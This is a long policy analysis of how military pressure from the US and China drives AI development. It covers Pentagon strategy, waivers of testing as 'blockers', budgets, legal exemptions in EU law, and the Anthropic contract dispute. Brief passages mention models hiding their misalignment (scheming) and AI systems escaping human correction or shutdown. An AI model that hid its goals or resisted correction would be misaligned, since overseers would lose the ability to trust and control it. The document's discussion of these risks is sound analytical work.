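# Why major powers' military pressure to accelerate AI research is hard to regulate

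## What military pressure on AI research is, and what regulating it would mean

Military pressure on AI research occurs when defence ministries, intelligence services and political leaders push for faster AI development because they expect AI to affect who wins wars. They buy AI systems, pay for the computers that run them, and oppose rules that would hold back the leading companies. Regulating that pressure would mean getting these governments, above all the United States and China, to accept and follow rules on a technology they think they may need against each other.

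Military AI is harder to regulate than medicines or aircraft. A state regulating those products writes rules for others and has inspectors and courts to enforce them. With military AI, the state is also the customer and may be the party most eager to go faster, and no higher authority can reliably make it stop.

### What a frontier model is, and who builds it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not the next. Some laws and proposals try to define frontier models by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations performed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international report under mainly Chinese leadership, defines frontier models by capability alone. The report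 calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but does not cover them.

Few countries can build a frontier AI model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on frontier AI, describes the cost as beyond most states and identifies two "producer states" in practice, the United States and China. In the United States, private companies build the models. A general-purpose model can be sold to nearly every industry, so investors will provide sums that a defence ministry would struggle to match. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, plans to make use of this money. In the AI strategy it issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of drawing on "hundreds of billions" in private investment.

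Private ownership gives companies some say in whether they do military work. Google worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme, and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The programme continued with another contractor, the data company Palantir.

### The office, the cyber unit and the targeting cell

Developers train a large language model on web text, books and computer code from many fields. The model can then summarise, plan, translate and program without special training for each task. The software around the model accounts for most of the differences between customers: which documents and data feeds the model can reach, which network it runs on, and who acts on its output.

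Office work is the most familiar case. Pentagon staff can use versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok through the GenAI.mil portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the work as unclassified and document-heavy, covering planning, policy, logistics and travel forms.

The most useful skill a model can offer a cyber unit is reading code. A model that can find bugs for a programmer can also find security holes for an attacker, or for a defender who wants to patch them first. US Cyber Command set up a task force in 2026 to get commercial models onto the most secret American networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays reporting by Politico. It was responding to a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that can find vulnerabilities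 faster than the best human hackers.

In the targeting cell, American forces use the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps. Computer-vision models, often trained for this one job, draw a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts check the labels. A language model can then find patterns over time in thousands of these detections, answer an analyst's questions in plain English and suggest what to do next. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could carry out a strike, and the user orders the strike from the same screen.

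The language model inside Maven was Claude, which Anthropic also sells to the public. Olson (2026) points out in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that a tool that helps people write marketing emails also helped the US military attack Iran. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already fallen out over contract terms, and hours before the attack President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but it was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers by September 2026. Michael has an interest in calling the change a success. Still, if ChatGPT or Grok can replace Claude in a targeting system within months, the language model is a general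 component, and much of what makes the system military is in the data and software around it.

A dual-use technology is useful for both civilian and military purposes. For frontier models, the two uses overlap almost completely. Improvements to the commercial product also help a ministry that wants better targeting software, so a rule that slows the commercial product slows the targeting software too. American forces are not alone in wanting such software. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose militaries now rely on AI to modernise targeting.

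### Four channels of pressure

Much of what a defence ministry does with AI is adopt existing models. A military could in principle do this quickly without accelerating research, but in practice its pressure reaches research through four channels.

- Money: the ministry pays for research, chips or data centres. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing and secure computing infrastructure, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*.
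- Guaranteed demand: a large, steady customer makes the next model a safer investment. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*.
- Removal of rules: officials waive tests, reviews and approvals that take time. Hegseth created a "barrier removal SWAT team" with authority to set aside requirements that no statute imposes, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account.
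- The argument that rivals must not win: leaders cite a competitor's progress as a reason to refuse restraint. In September 2026 President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China "by a lot", in remarks that appear in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Budgets, contracts and waivers are documented, and a legislature can cut or reverse them. The argument about rivals is harder to regulate because it requires no spending, and people can also use it to oppose civilian safety laws, including laws for companies that have never sold anything to an army.

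### Use limits, weapon limits and development limits

People who talk about regulating military AI often mean quite different rules.

A use limit is a rule on what a military may do with AI. The usual example is a requirement that a human decide whether to attack. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached an unwritten understanding of this type in November 2026.

A weapon limit bans or restricts a class of weapon. The most disputed class is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a national rule, restricts the development and use of these weapons but does not ban them. The directive may be revised. Michael told senators in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can now do, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s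 $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

A development limit restricts how fast AI systems may be developed, or how large or capable they may be. Examples include a ceiling on the FLOP anyone may use to train a model, and a pause on development. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for AI of every kind.

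A government can accept a limit on how military AI is used while refusing a limit on its development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did both in one interview, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He presented the understanding on human involvement as a major achievement, but said that it had nothing to do with the competition between the United States and China, and that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI.

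These positions are more consistent than they may seem. A military that keeps a human in the decision gains some protection and gives up little, because it still has the model, the chips and the engineers, and can drop the rule whenever it decides it must. But a country that stops training new models risks the capability itself, because it falls behind for as long as its rival continues and cannot recover the lost months.

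Whether the Pentagon accepts limits on how it uses AI depends on who writes them. It refused Anthropic's contract terms, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes". The administration also rejects limits on US AI development, though it favours slowing China's. Four days before Bessent's interview, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

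### Pragmatic limits

A limit is pragmatic only if someone could enforce it on a state that believes its own security is at stake, however much safer the limit would make the world. Such a state will keep a rule as long as breaking it looks worse than keeping it. That depends on whether the other side would notice a violation in time to respond, and on how badly the honest party would suffer if its rival cheated.

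The November understanding is weak on this test. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, nor have they settled which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. To an outside observer, a strike that an officer approved after a ten-second glance looks much like one that software launched alone. A ceiling on training compute might be easier to check, at least in part, because large data centres are hard to hide, but it would be far harder to get any government to sign one.

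An enforceable rule may still have little value, since states can faithfully follow a rule that doesn't require them to change what they do. A rule that looks unenforceable today may also become practical if inspection improves or governments change their minds about the danger. Knowing which rules are enforceable therefore narrows the options but doesn't settle which ones are desirable.

### Why governments see speed as the responsible choice

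It would be a mistake to treat the officials who press for speed as indifferent to risk. Many of them think delay is the greater risk, and Hegseth's strategy puts it bluntly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers intend.)

One reason militaries push to accelerate AI research is deterrence, the idea that a rival who expects to lose will not attack. An army without AI tools has cause to worry about facing one that has them, because they can let a small staff do the work of a much larger one. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The comparison measures efficiency, not how often the faster process picks the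 wrong target or whether it has deterred any rival.

Cyber defence is a more immediate reason to accelerate AI research. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. If so, defenders have little time to find and repair their own weaknesses. This is a strong case for giving defenders the best existing models, but a weaker one for building more capable models, since attackers may also use them. The counterargument is that somebody will build them anyway. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, argues that safeguards on models are brittle, that openly available models are only slightly behind the industry's best, and that no country controls what others release.

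Fear of a rival's lead also adds to the pressure, under almost any estimate of the gap. Michael told the Senate in May that the United States was six to 12 months ahead of China and had to stay ahead. In September Trump put the gap at a year or more, perhaps two, and gave that as his reason for keeping American AI closed to China. A state has reason to hurry if its lead is narrow and to protect that lead if it is wide. Rivals can reason the same way about each other, which is the root of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so both arm.

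### Why others see speed as the danger

The critics' first concern is testing. Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to learn how a model fails. Some failures are hard to find even with more time, such as when a model hides its own misalignment, which researchers call scheming. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memorandum that draws on the work of the testing organisation Apollo Research, treats scheming as a possible national security threat in itself. On that view, careful testing is part of military strength, because a military that quickly fields unreliable models weakens itself.

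Another worry is that military AI could escalate a conflict. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone has specified which decisions humans must make. He expects fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and Liao himself concedes that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error would start or prolong a war.

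The most far-reaching objection concerns loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. This danger comes from development itself, so keeping a human in the targeting cell does not remove it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on November 22, 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity staying in control of a superintelligence vastly smarter than people in every field. His company is competing to build more powerful models, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as an outsider's alarm. The likelihood of losing control is unknown. The World Internet Conference report lists it among its catastrophic risks and finds that the conditions that could trigger such risks are insufficiently understood. Governments can cite that uncertainty either to discount the danger or to argue for slowing down.

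## How the US government turns security concerns into faster AI development

American officials have responded to that uncertainty by choosing speed. The fullest written statement of this choice is the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War to its senior leaders and the military commands. It opens by citing Trump's executive order making American dominance in AI national policy, partly for national security. Hegseth then tells his staff that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

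A few lines later, Hegseth writes that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He estimates neither risk, and in the unclassified text he makes no exception for uses where a failure would do the most harm. His ranking could be right for an assistant that fills in travel forms but wrong for a tool that helps choose targets, and the strategy covers both. One of its seven "pace-setting projects" uses AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

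Hegseth also changed the incentives for officials. The Pentagon's digital and AI office must measure how quickly each project puts AI into use and report this monthly. It must also track how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and project funding will depend largely on those numbers. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. None of these measures counts the faults that testers catch before a system reaches the forces. A serious failure may show up later in poor mission results, after people have come to rely on the system.

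### Testing and authorisation as "blockers"

Hegseth uses the word "blocker" for anything that delays experiments or fielding, including contracting, hiring, certification, test and evaluation, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it can run on a government network). He wants staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He ordered Michael, the technology chief, to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

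Even with that limit, the board can act on many rules, because much of what governs military software is the department's own policy. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is one such policy. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention it, but nothing in its wording exempts it. In October he was still looking for rules that officials could change without new legislation, telling a panel at an army conference, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away", according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

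Congress can protect a rule from the board by writing it into law, and lawmakers have shown some interest in this. According to INSS's *artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, an analysis from the National Defense University, both armed services committees included AI provisions in their versions of the 2026 defence authorisation bill. These directed the department to integrate commercial AI, but also to develop governance frameworks and set up teams to oversee and assess models.

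The department has a serious reason to want faster approvals. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a year-long approval process gives soldiers an outdated one. If newer models are also more robust, as Hegseth believes, a slow review can leave the forces with a less reliable product. According to Air University, he told an industry audience that delays in testing, approvals and data sharing now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The American military also has two decades of records from real operations, which no rival can copy, but Hegseth complained that much of this data sits in closed systems where engineers cannot use it. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data now has seven days to justify the refusal.

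The main objection from procurement law is that the board makes oversight negotiable. A system used to have to pass every check unless someone made a case for skipping one, but now anyone who wants to keep a check may have to defend it before a board whose purpose is to remove barriers. The objection is strongest on staffing, because deciding which tests a project can safely skip takes experienced people, and the department has been losing its acquisition specialists to retirements, buyouts and job cuts. Hegseth also made "model objectivity" a leading criterion for purchases without telling contracting officers how to measure it.

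The harm depends on what the board waives. Skipping a duplicate security review does little harm, but skipping a realistic trial of a targeting tool could get people killed. A faster process with competent testers would resolve most of the department's complaint, so the case for reforming the process is stronger than the case for waivers.

The government's push for speed affects AI research less directly than talk of a race suggests. Hegseth made his 30-day deadline for fielding new models a main criterion for purchases. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, an alert to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects this to favour companies that update quickly and accept any lawful military use, and warns of tension with the safety guardrails on commercial products. But the 30 days start when the company releases the model, so a laboratory that spends an extra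 six months on safety tests before release is not penalised under the rule.

### A customer with three million staff

Military demand gives the laboratories a more direct reason to build. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial models intended for all three million of its civilian and military personnel. It had more than 800,000 individual users within about a month, according to an official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By November 2026 the department's AI user base had grown nearly twentyfold in a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael’s 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026). Neither figure measures how much people use the models or whether their work improves.

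Michael said the aim was to give the Pentagon the full abilities of models in which companies had already "invested hundreds of billions of dollars". By that account, the department is a large customer that arrived after demand from other buyers had already justified building the models. Its purchases make the next model a somewhat safer investment, but the companies would probably build it anyway.

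Armed forces are almost the only buyers of autonomous weapons. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. He argued that the technology was advancing faster than the military could buy it, Military Times reported. Most American combatant commands direct forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations, while the army, navy and other services buy the equipment. The new command would have its own powers over buying and deploying autonomous systems. Until it opens, Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together in short development cycles. It will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

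The Autonomous Warfare Command needs authority from Congress, and the Pentagon has a plan in case Congress doesn't grant it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027, as the date for a first working version. The project's leaders plan to consult Congress by the end of December and send Trump a candidate for commander by January 7. They write that if Congress passes no legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation could probably give the project some of the planned powers, but it cannot create a unified combatant command.

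The Senate's draft defence authorisation bill would create a similar command, but the two chambers have not agreed on it. In December the head of the House Armed Services Committee gave the plan little encouragement, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* said support for it looked tenuous.

Suppliers also help define what the military needs. Hegseth named Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, according to MeriTalk. They are to identify gaps in American capabilities and propose ways to fill them in a report due on January 28, 2027. Musk's xAI supplies Grok to the Pentagon, and Luckey founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Both men know the technology better than most officials, but they also stand to gain if the study finds large gaps.

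### Large requests and a reluctant Congress

In the 2026 fiscal year, direct spending on AI was modest by Pentagon standards. The budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 included $250 million for AI at Cyber Command and $450 million for applying autonomous systems to naval shipbuilding, according to MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI, Cyber Programs*. It also funded research directly, giving the Energy Department $150 million to develop "transformational" AI models for science and engineering. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which coordinated drone work, had $225 million.

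For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for that same group, more than 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* points out that this exceeds the whole request for the Marine Corps. Military Times puts the drone initiative at $53.6 billion and gives a breakdown:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
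- $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy"
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

The fourth item, about 8% of the total, sounds the most like AI research. Most of the rest is for aircraft, interceptors and transport, so a country can spend heavily on autonomous warfare without doing much to advance frontier models.

The request for computing matters more to frontier AI. The administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Other accounts group the money differently. Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* gives $58.5 billion for AI and battlefield command networks combined, while the $29.5 billion figure covers supercomputing and secure infrastructure. These categories overlap, so adding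 them would count some money more than once.

Little of this money is secure. The administration put both the $53.6 billion and the $46 billion into a $350 billion reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that Hegseth's plans for the new command depend on the same bill, from which he expects about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. But the House adopted a budget resolution that allows only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate has adopted none. Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will take control in January, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a monthly briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. By the end of November, even Republican lawmakers expected the $350 billion bill to stall, according to Defense Daily's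 *Defense Watch*.

Congress has not rejected military AI itself. Senate appropriators offered $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems through the ordinary budget, including $3 billion more for the autonomous warfare group. House appropriators objected mainly to splitting the funding between two budget processes, which they called "risky and uncoordinated". Michael had said in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider giving up some of its most expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The drone programme is therefore likely to survive in a smaller form.

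Trump responded to the stalemate on December 2 by writing that the full $1.5 trillion defence request "cannot be cut". He defended this by claiming that China's military spending, including subsidies, exceeded $4 trillion, several times more than outside estimates. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* notes that he has also directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work and to coordinate with it in handling those requests. That could complicate plans by Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, to examine contracts with private companies.

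### Public money beside private money

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI laboratories: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together they could bring in $800 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, by the Financial Times' count after their first-quarter results. The contracts equal about 0.1% of that sum. Larger public sums give a different picture:

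| Public money | Amount | Share of $725 billion | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four laboratory contracts | up to $0.8 billion | 0.1% | signed in 2025 |
| Senate appropriators' offer for drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | 0.9% | not enacted |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46 billion | 6.3% | requested, stalled |
| Drone and counter-drone request | $53.6 billion | 7.4% | requested, stalled |

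These percentages give only a sense of scale. The contract figures are ceilings, so the laboratories may receive less, and payments can be spread over more than one year. The contracts cover AI services and prototypes, while capital spending covers buildings, chips and other equipment, including data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Google's parent, Alphabet, is the only company on both lists.

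Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Washington influences frontier research less through money than by leaving companies free to build, removing obstacles, and giving a public reason why nobody should stop them.

Hegseth's plan fits this view, since he wants to use private capital rather than replace it. The government also offers some things that are hard to buy. Air University's account of his speech mentions an executive order to build data centres on military land and a joint effort with the Energy Department to find power for them. This help is valuable because many communities are trying to block data centres, and a company with plenty of cash can still lack a site.

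Better evidence comes from September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The government declined to help slow development even though the leaders of three frontier laboratories had said they would welcome it, and its refusal did not depend on a Pentagon contract.

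The effect of the government's permission is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without it. Investors expect profits from AI, so companies would be building frontier models even if no official had mentioned China. Trump's support makes a difference only if the United States would otherwise have slowed them down. It might have, given the mood in Congress and the states, but nobody can show by how much.

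Government money could also come to matter more if Congress approved $46 billion for government-owned computing. The state would then become one of the larger builders of AI infrastructure, and it could train models that no investor would pay for. The inference also fails for attack drones, because their production depends on what the Pentagon orders. As of late 2026, it holds for frontier models, the systems to which a development limit would apply.

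### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump extended the security argument to general AI policy in 2025. His AI Action Plan, published in July, treats technological dominance as a matter of national security and recommends removing regulations that slow AI development. In November he launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is building a shared computing platform for AI in science. Hegseth's strategy promises that the military will also benefit from this scientific programme.

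Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from passing and enforcing their own AI rules, but the Senate removed that moratorium from the July 2025 budget law. In December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that American companies could not win a race against foreign adversaries while complying with many different sets of state rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state law as an act of Congress could, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may make state legislators more cautious.

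By September 2026 Trump had reduced the case for faster AI development to a slogan. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said in Ireland, and nine days later he repeated it at the United Nations with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". He told the assembly that his administration would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and that the Justice Department would keep watch. RedState, a conservative site that supports him, published a long extract from the speech in *Trump* (2026).

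The argument behind the slogan is that AI will give a decisive advantage to whoever leads, regulation slows the leader, and China will not slow down in return, so regulation hands the advantage to China. If all of that is true, a unilateral pause would be reckless. But not every rule slows the leader. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reports that Democrats are preparing bills on electricity costs from data centres, independent safety assessments and companies' liability for harm. Safety assessments could delay a release, and liability could make companies more careful, but a rule about who pays for electricity has much less to do with how quickly a laboratory can train its next model.

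The slogan also does not define winning, so the argument for moving faster can be made indefinitely, whatever the gap between countries. Trump says the United States already leads by a wide margin, yet he does not treat that lead as room for caution. He has even presented winning as a way of dealing with AI's risks. That has some merit if a less careful country would otherwise lead, but being first does not make a model easier to control.

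Relying on the Justice Department leaves a similar gap. The department set up a task force in November on crimes involving advanced AI, whether committed by foreign adversaries or people in the US. Prosecutors can act when someone uses a model to break the law, but no federal law makes it a crime to train a model that is too powerful, so the task force has no power over the pace of development.

In November Trump sounded more flexible. Asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, provided that American rules did not leave the country in "a deep second position" to China, where, he claimed, companies face no comparable limits. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that it is unclear what level of safeguards he would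 accept. His claim about China is wrong, since China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, though this does not show that its rules slow its laboratories. Under Trump's condition, a guardrail is acceptable only if it barely slows development, which would rule out most development limits unless China adopted them too.

On November 19, Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and news outlets disagree about what kind of AI regulation he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust". If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international control and left room for an American law, but if he said "robust", he was ruling out much of what Democrats plan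 to introduce in January. He can veto any bill they pass.

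## Why laws and company rules rarely bind the military

AI laws usually exempt the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI each contain a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence activity. The United States has no general AI law, and its main written restraint on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon issued to itself. The remaining limits are the rules that companies attach to their own products, but when Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to two such rules in 2026, the Pentagon replaced the company.

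### The exemptions in European law

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, preserves member states' powers over national security. It also excludes any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers targeting software whether an army or a private contractor runs it.

The legislators had a legal reason to exempt military AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so a regulation that governed their armies would have invited a court challenge. The Act's preamble adds that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But international law has no specific rules for such systems, and governments at the UN are still arguing about whether to write any.

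The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. The exemption for national security is slightly narrower. A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Intelligence services therefore keep some formal obligations, though they already had most of them under other treaties. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China and Russia have not signed it.

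Both texts also leave out most research. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and the convention has a similar clause for systems not yet available for use. The Act comes closest to limiting development when it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but may still train a model a hundred times larger. Deleting the military exemption would bring armies under a product-safety law, which might make their systems more reliable but would do little to slow anybody's research.

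### When an army uses a civilian model

If a company sells a model to banks and hospitals in Europe and a defence ministry later uses it to plan air strikes, the company still has duties under the EU's AI Act, because they arise when it puts the model on the European market. It must document the model and, if the model is above the threshold for systemic risk, manage those risks. The ministry's own use falls outside the Act, even if it has not changed the model. A product offered for both civilian and military work must comply with the Act, but according to the preamble, this does not restrict what the armed forces do with it.

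The law is less clear about a model that a company builds only for an army. Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems", but the duties on the largest developers concern "models", which are components of systems, so a regulator could argue that those duties still apply. A developer that never offered the model to anyone else could reply that it had not put it on the market in the ordinary sense.

The surviving duties may constrain the military less than they seem to, because it may not use the same version of a model as civilians. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes how the versions of Claude differ. The commercial version has three layers of protection: training that steers the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can intervene,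 and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, keeps some of the training. Its monitoring records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, but cannot interrupt any activity. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy on the Pentagon's systems. A regulator who carefully tested the commercial version would therefore still know fairly little about how Claude Gov behaves in a targeting cell.

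### A directive the Pentagon can rewrite

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon can comply without a person approving each attack if people exercised their judgment earlier, when they designed and tested it and decided where and when to release it. Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before development starts and again before the weapons reach the forces.

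The secretary can amend or cancel the directive with a signature, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. The directive also falls under the Barrier Removal Board's authority. An outsider who believed the Pentagon had violated the directive would probably have no case in court.

The directive still has some value. It has lasted more than a decade under presidents of both parties, partly because commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons that hit the wrong target. Whatever the directive says, American forces must also follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the directive restrains the department only as long as its leaders want it to, and in 2026 they were looking for rules to remove.

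### Secrecy and the powers of Congress

Classification makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the military follows any limit on how it uses AI. Journalists and academics cannot see what a model does on a secret network, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records. Even the supplier may not know how its model is used. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, so if an officer broke the contract, the company would most likely learn of it from a leak or from a contractor who mentioned it.

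Congress can see more, because its defence, intelligence and spending committees have staff with security clearances and can demand classified briefings. But a member who learns something alarming in a closed session cannot repeat it in public, which makes it hard to build support for a new rule.

Congress regulates the military mainly through two annual bills. The defence authorisation act sets policy and can turn a Pentagon practice into law. The spending act supplies the money and can forbid the department to use it for a given purpose. A rule in either act is more likely to survive a president's opposition than a separate AI bill, because the acts pay for things that both parties want. For example, Congress overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 authorisation act.

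So far Congress has mostly used defence authorisation acts to ask for information about autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. These requirements give lawmakers a chance to object, but they don't stop the Pentagon from changing the directive or deploying the weapons. The annual act can also speed up military AI. The Senate's plan for an autonomous warfare command would do so if it stays in the fiscal 2027 act, which was still unfinished in early December 2026.

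Congress's control over funding is a stronger power, and it has used it against military research before. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. This is one of the few cases in which American lawmakers stopped defence research because they disliked its direction. But a classified annex to the same act let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, out of public view. The project also depended on Pentagon money, unlike a privately financed frontier model.

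### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was a willing supplier. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with those bans in place.

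In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Hegseth then made the demand general policy in his January strategy, which required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language.

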